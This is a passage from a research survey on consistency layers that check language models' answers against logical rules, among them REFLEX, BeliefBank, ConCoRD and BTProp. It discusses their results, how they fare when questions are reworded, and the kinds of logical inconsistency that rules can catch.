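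Another of these settings may hide contradictions. REFLEX ignores the rule linking a statement to its negation when their scores differ by 0.3 or less, because Kassner and colleagues take this as a sign of uncertainty. If the scores measure the model's confidence that each sentence is true, as they appear to, REFLEX would also ignore the rule when a model gave both sentences 0.95, and the solver could miss the direct contradiction between them.

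### More consistent, but not more accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on questions from three datasets. They measured consistency as 1 − τ, using the rules in each question's graph.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
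| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed between 65% and 76% of the rule violations but hardly changed accuracy. It answered about two more questions correctly on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz.

The solver minimised violations of the same rules that the score counts, which makes the rise in consistency less impressive. The rise shows that the solver could satisfy most of the model's rules at once, but a model that wrote poor rules could score just as well. Each graph also covers a single question, so the results don't show whether an answer agrees with answers to other questions. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions as future work.

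BeliefBank's solver made answers much more accurate but REFLEX did not, likely for two reasons. First, BeliefBank's exclusion rules caught many of Macaw's mistaken yes answers. In REFLEX's multiple-choice tests, the model already has to pick a single option, so a rule against choosing two adds little. Second, BeliefBank's rules came from outside the model. A model that is wrong about spiders may also write false premises about them.

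Kassner and colleagues tested which types of rule mattered by leaving out one type at a time. They used the EntailmentBank questions on which they had tuned the system, where the model alone had a consistency of 87.5%.

| Rules given to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All | 96.1% |
| Without the rules the model wrote | 93.8% |
| Without the negation rules | 90.4% |
| Without the rules about the answer options | 95.8% |

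The negation rules mattered most, and the model did not write them. A program adds the same negation rule to every statement, and a small separate model writes the negated sentence. The rules the model did write accounted for 2.3 points, though they also supplied most of the statements that the program negated.

Accuracy on these tuning questions rose from 78.6% to 81.8%. It rose only half a percentage point on the test questions from the same dataset, so much of the gain on the tuning questions probably came from tuning or chance.

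### What went wrong

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered wrongly. They attributed roughly 30% of the errors to missing rules, 30% to false beliefs, and 10% each to bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with more than one acceptable answer. They say the total exceeds 100% because an error can belong to several categories, but these figures add up to 90%, so they can only be approximate.

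When asked which organ a human cannot survive without, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because its graph had no rule that a person can live with one lung. False beliefs also caused errors. The model had correctly rejected the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it had high confidence in two false premises, that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the right answer to a wrong one. Self-queries could not prevent this because the model confirmed both premises when asked.

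Many of the bad rules confused "some" with "all". From "Some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "A spider is a kind of animal", the model concluded that spiders catch their prey with trickery. It also reasoned that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

Building the graph is also slow. Each request to expand or score a node took about two seconds, and a typical graph had around 600 nodes, according to an estimate in the paper's appendix. The requests would take about ten seconds if run in parallel as far as possible and many minutes if run one after another, while the solver needed less than a millisecond.

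All these results come from Entailer, a model that Tafjord and colleagues trained to write and judge premises. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with general chat models too, but said this still had to be tested. They sketched prompts that would have a model explain a statement in two steps and then answer "Is s true?" and "Does p imply h?"

### Later versions that use prompts

Researchers have since had chat models do most of the individual tasks. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) describes TREEWISE, which replaced earlier trained components with prompts to a GPT model for writing premises and checking whether they imply a conclusion. Unlike REFLEX, it looks for support in documents.

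In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) criticised belief graphs for showing only disconnected slices of what a model knows. They prompted GPT-4 for general facts that would support the right answers to hundreds of questions. Questions from school science exams produced 20,561 facts, which fell to 8,722 after repeats and facts implied by others were removed. More than half of these were never used in a proof. Adding a selection of the facts to Wikipedia let the system trace up to 8% more answers to supporting text. The method finds useful facts but has no solver to check them for contradictions.

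BTProp, introduced in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is the closest test of the whole idea. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 8B to judge statements that language models have written. The model expands each statement into a tree by splitting it into separate claims, writing premises for and against it, or writing corrected versions of it. For the premises and corrections, an NLI model determines how each new statement relates to the one above it.

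BTProp treats the model's confidence as imperfect evidence that a statement is true. On a set of labelled statements, the confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements but also for 32% of the false ones. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, confidence of at least 0.9 raises the probability that it is true to 67%. Confidence was below 0.2 for 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

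In an example from Hou and colleagues, the model gives a true statement about the temperature of stars a confidence of only 0.1. On its own, that score implies a 29% chance that the statement is true. BTProp then adds two related statements, one that the original implies, which the model accepts with high confidence, and one that contradicts the original, which it gives a low score. If the original is false, BTProp treats each of these as equally likely to be true or false. Multiplying the probabilities gives

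- original true: 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234
- original false: 0.30 × (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32) × (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.0306

so the chance that the original is true rises to 0.0234/(0.0234 + 0.0306), or 43%. Two supporting statements are not enough to reverse the verdict here, which is one reason to build larger trees.

The table shows how well GPT-3.5 Turbo detected false statements on a science benchmark. AUROC and F1 both treat false statements as the positive class.

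| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 75.5 | 42.1 |
| BTProp, all three ways of expanding | 79.1 | 56.5 |
| Only splitting statements | 67.9 | 43.3 |
| Only premises for and against | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| Only corrected versions | 77.4 | 53.0 |

The complete BTProp method helped, but using premises alone, the part most like REFLEX, did worse than asking the model directly. Most of the benefit came from corrected versions of the statement. To write them, the model turns the statement into a question, answers it several times and inserts each answer into the original sentence. This shows what the model says when no answer is suggested to it, which seems to be better evidence than the reasons it invents for a claim it is given. Still, this is not a direct test of REFLEX, because BTProp neither asks the model to confirm its rules nor compares competing answers in one graph.

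Hou and colleagues also tested maieutic prompting with both models on two benchmarks. Its F1 was lower than direct questioning's in all four comparisons, for example 27.2 against 42.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the science questions. Its accuracy was higher in three of the four, apparently because it labelled few statements false on benchmarks where most were true. The scoring may have put it at a disadvantage, because Hou and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1, and maieutic prompting returns only true or false, so it probably had no cut-off to adjust. Even so, the gains that Jung and colleagues reported for GPT-3 did not clearly carry over to another task and newer models.

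Another group of systems replaces strict rules with arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to write arguments for and against a claim and to score them. A fixed formula then combines the scores. If the claim starts at v and the supporting side is stronger than the opposing side by d, the new score is v + (1 − v)d. If the opposing side is stronger by d, the score is v − vd. A claim that starts at 0.5, with support of 0.85 and opposition of 0.70, ends at 0.575 and counts as true. Accuracy was comparable to that of simpler prompting, as it was with REFLEX, but a user can change an argument's score and see how the verdict changes.

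*MArgE* (2025) merges argument trees written by several different models. This could help with mistakes that one model repeats in both its answer and its reasons, if the other models don't share them.

These systems show that a chat model can write and score rules, but none of them combines rules written by the model, questions to the model about those rules, and a solver that compares all the answer options. So they don't show how well REFLEX would work on a current model.

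Newer models still contradict themselves, so a solver still has inconsistencies to resolve. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations among 11 to 51 objects, such as their order along a line. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did better than smaller models but were not fully consistent. Automatic repair could recover the correct relations when errors were sparse. However, the rules in that test were certain to be correct because they follow from the definition of order. Rules that a model writes about animals or rivers may be wrong, and their errors may not be sparse, because one misconception can affect many premises.

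## Does a consistency layer survive rewording?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer or its confidence, and a consistency layer uses both as input. If the model's other answers outweigh the unstable one, the layer's output stays the same. If two competing sets of beliefs score about equally well, the rewording can instead change the layer's output even for statements whose raw answers stayed the same. Wording can affect the result at six points.

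| Input | How wording affects it | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A template or a small model turns a fact or an answer into a sentence | All the systems |
| Negation | A small model writes it, or a program adds a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that" | REFLEX, maieutic prompting |
| Confidence | The model gives it for one particular sentence | All the systems |
| Model-written rules | The model may write different premises for a reworded statement | REFLEX, maieutic prompting |
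| NLI judgement | The NLI model compares two sentences as written | ConCoRD, maieutic prompting |
| Order of questions | Earlier answers become part of later prompts | BeliefBank with feedback |

The NLI judgement is known to be fragile. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested NLI models on slightly reworded sentences, using only rewordings that the model itself classified as equivalent to the original. The models' predictions about how the sentences related to others still changed. Performance fell by an average of 12.92% on familiar kinds of data and 23.71% on unfamiliar ones. Arakelyan and colleagues looked for rewordings that would cause errors, so an ordinary paraphrase probably does less harm.

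Some layers also magnify small shifts in these numbers. For Macaw-Large, ConCoRD discards any relation with a probability below 0.855, so a contradiction with a probability of 0.85 carries no penalty. At 0.86, the penalty under the tuned setting is about 0.49, enough to overturn an answer with a probability of up to about 0.65. Similarly, REFLEX's rescaling cuts the weight of a model-written rule from 0.71 to 0.17 when its score drops from 0.99 to 0.95.

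Evidence that confidence is stable on average doesn't show whether a consistency layer survives rewording, because the solver uses the model's confidence in individual statements. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) tested several ways of estimating confidence on ten sets of paraphrases, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase per sentence, and each method's score was about the same on all ten. But these scores cover a whole dataset, so they can stay the same while the model's confidence in one statement falls and its confidence in another rises.

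### One rewording, three changed beliefs

Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether swallows are birds (confidence 0.9), whether they are fish (0.6) and whether they have gills (0.5). The layer adds a penalty of 1.0 for accepting both "bird" and "fish", 0.8 for accepting "fish" without "gills" and 0.8 for accepting "bird" with "gills". The table gives the total penalty for every possible set of final beliefs under three wordings of the question about fish. All the numbers are invented.

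| Bird | Fish | Gills | Raw "fish" answer: yes, 0.60 | Yes, 0.35 | No, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| yes | yes | no | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| yes | no | yes | 1.40 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| yes | no | no | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| no | yes | no | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| no | no | yes | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| no | no | no | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.40 |

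With the first wording, the lowest-penalty set of beliefs is that a swallow is a fish with gills and not a bird, with a penalty of 0.90. The second wording lowers the confidence in "fish" to 0.35, but all three raw answers are still yes. The lowest-penalty set is now that a swallow is a bird without gills and not a fish, with a penalty of 0.85, so all three final beliefs change. With the third wording, the raw answer about fish changes to no, but the final beliefs are the same as with the second.

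Without the layer, the belief about fish changes when the answer switches between yes and no. With the layer, all three beliefs change when the confidence in a yes about fish crosses 0.4. A rewording that lowers this confidence from 0.41 to 0.39 therefore changes all three beliefs, even though the answer is still yes. If the confidence is already below 0.4, a rewording that turns the yes into a firm no doesn't change any of them.

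The result can withstand more rewording when there is a larger gap between the lowest total penalty for any set of beliefs and the next lowest. Suppose a yes with confidence 0.6 counts as +0.6 and a no with confidence 0.35 counts as −0.35. If the rules and penalties stay fixed, the final beliefs cannot change unless the sizes of the shifts in these numbers, summed over all the statements, reach the gap. With the first wording the gap was 0.20, and the rewording lowered the number for "fish" by 0.25, so the gap did not rule out a change. A program could find the gap by excluding the set with the lowest penalty and running the solver again.

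### When the layer stores both wordings

Asking each question in several wordings and giving all the answers to the solver could help, but only if a rule connects the wordings. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues replaced each sentence with a numeric identifier before solving, so "A rat has a tail" and "Rats have tails" would be unrelated statements without such a rule. ConCoRD can supply one, because it treats two statements as equivalent if the NLI model predicts that each implies the other.

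Linking the wordings still counts the same evidence twice. In the swallow example, suppose the layer stores two wordings of the question about fish, both answered yes with a confidence of 0.35, and a strong rule makes them agree. The penalty for rejecting "fish" is now 0.70 instead of 0.35, which raises the total penalty for "bird, not fish, no gills" from 0.85 to 1.20. The set with the lowest penalty is again the fish with gills, at 0.90. Storing the second wording reversed the result even though its answer and confidence were the same as the first's. Averaging the confidences first and storing one entry would avoid this.

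Kassner and colleagues report a failure in which the number of supporting statements had a similar effect. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed the answer to yes. The model also accepted that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules that weakly suggested "cat" from such properties together outweighed the strong rule against it. Suppose each catlike property adds 0.25 to the penalty for denying "cat", and accepting "cat" carries a penalty of 1.1. With four properties, the penalty for denying is 1.0, so the solver keeps the correct answer. A fifth raises that penalty to 1.25 and reverses the answer, even if it only rewords one of the first four.

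Outside a controlled test, a layer must also recognise when differently worded questions concern the same thing. In a real exchange printed by Kassner and colleagues, a model answers that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue. It also names oxygen as the gas that plants produce, then answers that the gas plants produce is green. To detect that "green" contradicts the earlier colours, a layer has to link "the gas plants produce" to oxygen. BeliefBank avoided this problem because its questions and rules used the same fixed phrases.

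### The order of questions

BeliefBank's feedback makes its answers depend on which questions come first. Macaw correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but answered that it isn't when the prompt included an earlier mistake, "A poodle is not a mammal". If a rewording had caused that mistake, the rewording would also have changed the answer to a question that nobody had reworded. Kassner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to order but don't report scores for different orders.

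The content of the earlier statements probably matters more than their number. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how statements placed in a prompt change a model's judgements of what is true. The pattern of changes depended on the kind of statement, but stayed much the same when the prompts contained fewer statements.

Early changes can also spread through the solver. In a brief test without feedback, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct all the wrong beliefs stored after the first batch of questions, six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher, not counting the direct benefit of the corrections. A rewording that introduced early mistakes could presumably do harm in the same way.

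Without feedback or such corrections, the order of the questions should not affect the final result. BeliefBank's solver works from the raw answers to all the questions, so it ends up with the same problem in any order, and only a tie between two sets with the lowest total penalty could produce different beliefs. Feedback added less than one point of F1 to the solver's result, so leaving it out would remove the dependence on order with little loss in F1.

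### Settings and ambiguous words

ConCoRD's results depend on tuning and on the NLI model. Mitchell and colleagues found that β, which balances the original answers against the relations, needed more careful tuning than the threshold for discarding relations. On one set of image questions, almost any threshold worked well if β was chosen to suit it, but some values of β worked badly whatever the threshold.

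The next table shows how the NLI model affected the results for the three-billion-parameter Macaw, whose raw F1 was 0.855. ANLI and MNLI are the datasets used to train the NLI models.

| NLI model | F1 with ConCoRD | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-XXL, trained on ANLI | 0.892 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on MNLI | 0.918 | 0.063 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on ANLI | 0.931 | 0.076 |

The choice of NLI model can therefore halve the benefit. ALBERT came last here but first on the questions people had typed into Google. Even in the best case, ConCoRD changed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's answers, about 8% of the total, and 277 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

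Converting answers into statements can also fail. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small model for this step, and its output matched the reference sentences with only 62.8% accuracy on validation data. Many mismatches may be harmless differences in phrasing. But in one of the image questions, a bad conversion kept the NLI model from finding the relations that would have corrected the answer.

REFLEX rejected the expected answer to one exam question because of the word "always". The question asks which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the expected answer is mountain glaciers. The model initially rated this answer true and its negation false. But it also gave high confidence to the statement that glaciers would not always be there, so the solver reversed both ratings. Kassner and colleagues consider this arguably correct if "always" is taken literally.

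REFLEX wrongly accepted river deltas on this same question, relying on a premise that water reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The literal reading that counted against glaciers would also have ruled out that premise. The solver could not detect this mismatch because it received only truth values, confidences and rules. Removing "always" from the question might have prevented both errors, but it would also change the literal meaning, so it is not strictly a rewording. Kassner and colleagues suggest attaching the question's context to each statement to clarify its meaning.

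### An unexplained difference in the raw scores

The BeliefBank and ConCoRD papers report very different scores for the same model, Macaw-Large, before any correction. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) later repeated the measurement using the ConCoRD setup.

| | BeliefBank | ConCoRD | Calanzone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
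| Facts | 12,525 | 12,636 | 12,636 |
| Wording of the questions | no template given | templates such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" | same prompts as ConCoRD |
| Raw F1 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.81 |
| Raw consistency | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.83 |

The consistency scores are hard to compare because the papers describe different numbers of rules (2,612 for BeliefBank and 4,060 for ConCoRD). The F1 scores should be comparable because the facts are nearly the same, and the 111 additional facts can't explain the difference in F1. Calanzone and colleagues put the share of true facts at about 10%. On that basis, even if all the additional facts were true and the model accepted every one, BeliefBank's F1 would rise only to about 0.71.

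A different template could explain the gap. In BeliefBank's test, Macaw accepted about 83 false statements for every 100 true ones. If it still accepted 98% of the true statements, an F1 of 0.831 would mean it accepted only about 38 false ones per 100 true ones. Perhaps beginning with "Is it true that" makes the model less likely to accept an absurd statement. But the answer options, the method of reading the model's choice or some other detail could also differ between the tests. Calanzone and colleagues' result makes a simple error in the ConCoRD paper unlikely, but they didn't test other wordings.

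Neither original paper explains the 13.8-point gap, so its cause remains unknown. The gap is larger than the 8.3 points that ConCoRD added to Macaw-Large's F1. If the template caused the gap, choosing a better template would have helped more than adding the layer. Asking Macaw-Large about the same facts with several templates would show whether the template is the cause.

### Why high consistency does not show stability

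In the swallow example, the raw answers satisfy one of four applicable rules (the ban on being both a bird and a fish counts as two), so their consistency is 25%. After correction, consistency is 100% with every wording, even though the swallow is classified as a fish with gills under the first wording and a bird without gills under the second. The score, 1 − τ, measures whether the beliefs within one set fit together, so two sets can both score perfectly while disagreeing about everything.

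BeliefBank's solver, like REFLEX's, optimizes for the same rules used to score consistency, so a high score is partly to be expected. ConCoRD is a partial exception because its solver used the NLI model's relations, while Mitchell and colleagues scored it on BeliefBank's hand-made rules. Its consistency gain therefore extends beyond the relations given to the solver, but it was measured on only one set of wordings.

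In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a layer that adjusts a model's probabilities so that related forecasts agree. The layer improved consistency on the checks they had optimised it for, but not on other checks, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate. A layer that makes answers obey a list of rules may likewise fail to improve agreement between rewordings, unless that agreement is one of the rules.

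### Rebuilding the graph

A direct test would build the whole set of beliefs again from reworded inputs and compare the results:

1. Write several versions of each statement and have people check that the meaning is unchanged.
2. For each version, run every step again, including the negations, confidences, rules, NLI judgements and solver. Keep the tuned settings fixed, since retuning could hide the effect.
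3. Run the original wording more than once to measure random variation, and try different orders if the system uses feedback.
4. Match the statements across versions and count how many raw answers and how many final beliefs changed.

The last step should record the two kinds of change together. This table shows invented results for 1,000 statements in two wordings.

| | Final belief unchanged | Final belief changed |
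|---|---|---|
| Raw answer unchanged | 860 | 40 |
| Raw answer changed | 70 | 30 |

Rewording changed 10% of the raw answers but only 7% of the final beliefs, so this layer made the beliefs more stable overall. It kept 70 changes in the raw answers from reaching the final beliefs, but it also changed 40 beliefs whose raw answers had stayed the same. Those 40 can't be seen from the overall rates alone. Accuracy also matters, because a layer that rejected every statement would be perfectly stable but wrong about every true one.

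REFLEX would be harder to test because the model may write different premises each time. The simplest solution is to compare only the beliefs about the answer options, which appear in every graph. If an NLI model were used to match the premises, its own sensitivity to wording would affect the measurement.

Which rewordings a tester chooses also matters. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generated paraphrases of factual questions, some of which led models to wrong answers. These tended to be slightly longer and more complex than the harmless paraphrases, but length alone did not clearly distinguish the two. A tester therefore needs a varied set of paraphrases rather than just the longest ones.

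No published study appears to have tested whether a consistency layer survives rewording. Such a test would be easy to run on BeliefBank or ConCoRD, since the data and Macaw are public and ConCoRD's solver took less than 4 milliseconds per question on average.

Jung and colleagues tested the robustness of maieutic prompting with contrast sets, in which small edits to a statement can change the correct answer. On CREAK, accuracy was 77.4% on the contrast set, compared with 85.2% on the ordinary development questions. Contrast sets test whether the answer changes when it should, so these results don't show whether it stays the same when only the wording changes.

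In the closest experiment, from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar et al., 2023), a system reads a story one sentence at a time and keeps a graph of what each character believes. After "Bob then moves the celery to the box", a language model writes the resulting state, "The celery is in the box", and an NLI model finds older entries that contradict it. The system then updates the graphs of the characters who saw the move. To answer a question about a character, the system gives the language model only the sentences represented in that character's graph.

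This raised GPT-3's accuracy on a standard set of such stories by 38 points, to 92%. Sclar and colleagues also paraphrased the sentences from which the system builds its graphs, and it was much more robust than models trained specifically for the task. This suggests that a belief graph can remain useful when its inputs are reworded. But the story determines what each character believes, and the system only has to recover it. BeliefBank and REFLEX have no such text, because their graphs consist of the model's own answers, which may change with the wording.

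## Which logical inconsistencies can rules catch?

A consistency layer can detect a contradiction only if one of its rules covers it. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) separates logical inconsistencies, which break a rule of formal logic, from informal ones, such as applying different moral standards to similar cases. Its logical group includes violations of negation, symmetry and transitivity, as well as conflicting answers to questions with the same meaning. Another survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds implication. The table also includes contraposition and mutual exclusion.

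| Kind | Example of contradictory answers |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Accepts "A swallow is a bird" but rejects "Swallows belong to the birds" |
| Negation | Accepts both "A swallow has gills" and "It is false that a swallow has gills" |
| Implication | Accepts "A swallow is a bird" but rejects "A swallow is an animal" |
| Contraposition | Accepts "Every bird has feathers" but rejects "Anything without feathers is not a bird" |
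| Symmetry and reversal | Accepts "Austria borders Hungary" but rejects "Hungary borders Austria" |
| Transitivity | Accepts that the Danube is longer than the Rhine and the Rhine longer than the Thames, but not that the Danube is longer than the Thames |
| Mutual exclusion | Accepts both "A swallow is a bird" and "A swallow is a fish" |

Researchers use some of these terms in conflicting ways. "Self-consistency" can mean that similar questions get similar explanations, that a model's reasoning matches its final answer, or that its answers do not contradict each other. Salla and colleagues use it for a majority vote over repeated samples. "Factual consistency" usually means agreement with a source document in summarization research, but Cheng and colleagues use it for agreement with real-world knowledge. A faithful summary of a false document would be consistent only in the first sense.

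Researchers can also classify the same contradiction in different ways. Cheng and colleagues call it a failure of transitivity when a model accepts that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denies that a magpie has wings. In BeliefBank this would be a violated implication, because "if X is a bird, X has wings" is a fixed rule there rather than one of the model's answers.

A rule for each kind of inconsistency is easy to write, but few researchers have measured what each rule contributes. The next table gives the closest results from the systems in earlier sections.

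| Kind | Rule | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | p if and only if p′ | ConCoRD | Not separated from other relations |
| Negation | exactly one of p and not-p | REFLEX | Consistency 96.1% with the negation rules, 90.4% without |
| Implication | if p, then q | ConCoRD, implications only | F1 from 0.831 to 0.827 (Macaw-Large), 0.855 to 0.917 (Macaw-3B) |
| Contraposition | if not q, then not p | Any MaxSAT layer with "if p, then q" | The same constraint as implication |
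| Symmetry and reversal | if x is married to y, y is married to x | *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* | Not separated from other rules |
| Transitivity | if x > y and y > z, then x > z | *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* | Repair recovered the right order when errors were sparse |
| Mutual exclusion | not both p and q | ConCoRD, contradictions only | F1 from 0.831 to 0.892 (Macaw-Large), 0.855 to 0.865 (Macaw-3B) |

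Cheng and colleagues point out that most methods target one kind of consistency, and that improving it need not improve the others. Symmetry rules apply to relations such as "borders" but not to "is the parent of", which holds in only one direction. A model that fails a reversed question may not know the answer. Novikova and colleagues cite work on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This is a gap in knowledge, not an inconsistency, unless the model gives an answer that conflicts with its original one.

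### One broken rule, two scores

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) measured several kinds of inconsistency in models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers trained one of them, RoBERTa-base, to judge pairs of statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", where the first, if true, determines whether the second is true. When the model accepted the first statement, it judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. When it got the second wrong, it should have rejected the first, but it did so only 16.5% of the time.

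A rule and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, so the same pairs of answers violate both. The implication and contraposition scores differ because they divide those pairs by different totals, so the gap is not evidence that models handle implication well and contraposition badly. Hase and colleagues also report that, when the model wrongly rejected the main statement, it got the implied one right 58.3% of the time. Together, the three rates give approximate counts per 1,000 main statements the model accepted.

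| | Implied statement right | Implied statement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement accepted | 856 | 144 |
| Main statement rejected | 40 | 28 |

The 144 broken pairs make up 14% of the top row, where the model got the implied statement wrong, and 84% of the right-hand column, where it rejected the main statement. The model rejected about 6% of all main statements, so it was more likely to reject one when it got the implied statement wrong, though rejection was still uncommon.

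The violation rate τ has the same weakness. Replacing every rule with its contrapositive would change the consistency score even if all the answers stayed the same. The choice between a rule and its contrapositive makes no difference to a solver. If the solver repaired all 144 pairs, both scores would reach 100%.

Hase and colleagues measured how often a different model, BART-base, gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question, using two other datasets. The answers matched 69.5% of the time on zsRE and 25.8% on Wikidata5m. On zsRE, agreement was 91.8% when the original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. The Wikidata5m figure probably exaggerates the instability, since some questions have several right answers. If a scientist won two awards and the model named a different one each time, its answers would count as inconsistent even though both were right.

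These figures come from different models and data, so they cannot be used to determine whether rewording causes more inconsistencies than implication. That comparison requires testing the same model on the same facts.

### How current models do

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of inconsistency on the same models. They wrote 350 questions from templates, gave each one four reformulations, and queried the models in April 2026. In the table, "double negation" covers questions such as "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?", and "reversed" means that negating the question should reverse the answer. The last column is the share of questions for which the model answered the original and all four reformulations correctly.

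| Model | Contrapositive | Double negation | Reversed | Passive voice | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
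| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Moving a "not" hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance far more than changing to the passive voice did, but more reasoning closed most of the gap. For GPT-5.4, more reasoning raised the share of fully correct sets from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions with "all" and "some", where the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions.

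The figures for each kind seem to count agreement between the original and reformulated answers, right or wrong, although Gu and Chen say that both answers must be right. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores 95.4% on double negation but got only 92.9% of the original questions right. Double negation applies to every set, so the score could not be higher than 92.9% if both answers had to be right.

These results are not comparable with the 16.5% for RoBERTa, because they measure whether a model can apply a rule given in the prompt, not whether its own beliefs are consistent with each other. A typical question gives the rule that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining, and the fact that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet.

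Models still handle negation inconsistently when the prompt doesn't supply the facts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared answers to ordinary questions with answers to their negated versions. A model that names the Danube as a river that flows through Vienna should name a different river when asked for one that doesn't. The eight models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6% of the time. A consistency layer could catch the repeated answers with a rule that no answer fits both versions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also found low consistency on negation and spatial exclusivity, a form of mutual exclusion. Larger models were not always more consistent.

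### Contradictions that no pair reveals

The statements "A swallow is a bird", "No bird has gills" and "A swallow has gills" can't all be true, though any two of them can. ConCoRD compares two statements at a time, so it misses the contradiction unless its NLI model supplies the missing fact from its training. BeliefBank catches it because "if X is a bird, X has no gills" is a fixed rule, which leaves only two statements to compare. But its solver can't change that rule, even if the rule is wrong. In REFLEX, a rule can connect several premises to a conclusion, so all three statements can be beliefs that the solver may change.

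The time needed to check every group of three statements grows quickly with the number of statements. Among n statements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 100 statements, that makes 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At one second per check, the pairs would take about 83 minutes and the triples about 45 hours.

Checking triples is not always enough either. He and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily large set of claims can agree in every pair and still be contradictory. In a small version of their construction, a workshop has four talks and three time slots. Six claims, one for each pair of talks, state that the two talks take place at different times. Any five of these claims can be true together, but all six would require a fourth slot, so only a check of all six would reveal the conflict.

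A logic solver can test all the statements together without listing the groups, but something must first translate each statement into a formula.

### Checking all the answers with a solver

In Salla and colleagues' system, the language model does this translation. Suppose one premise is that Room 1 holds one meeting at a time. Let a stand for "Meeting A is in Room 1", b for "Meeting B is in Room 1" and o for "Meetings A and B overlap". The premise becomes ¬(a ∧ b ∧ o), which means that a, b and o cannot all be true.

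If the model answers that the premises imply a statement, the system adds that statement to a running list. If it answers that they contradict the statement, the system adds the negation, and an "unknown" adds nothing. After t answers, the solver checks whether

Bₜ = premises ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ

has a solution, where each ψ is what one answer added. If the model labels a, b and o as implied, B₁ and B₂ have solutions but B₃ doesn't. The solver reports that a, b and o conflict, and the model proposes a repair. The system prefers repairs that leave earlier answers alone, so o is the most likely to change. If the question about overlap had come before the one about Meeting B's room, b would probably change instead.

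Salla and colleagues tested the system on 390 sets of premises about relations, timing, policies and situations with incomplete information. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows averages across five models.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of consistent sets | Answers to change for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| Solver check, conflicts become "unknown" | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
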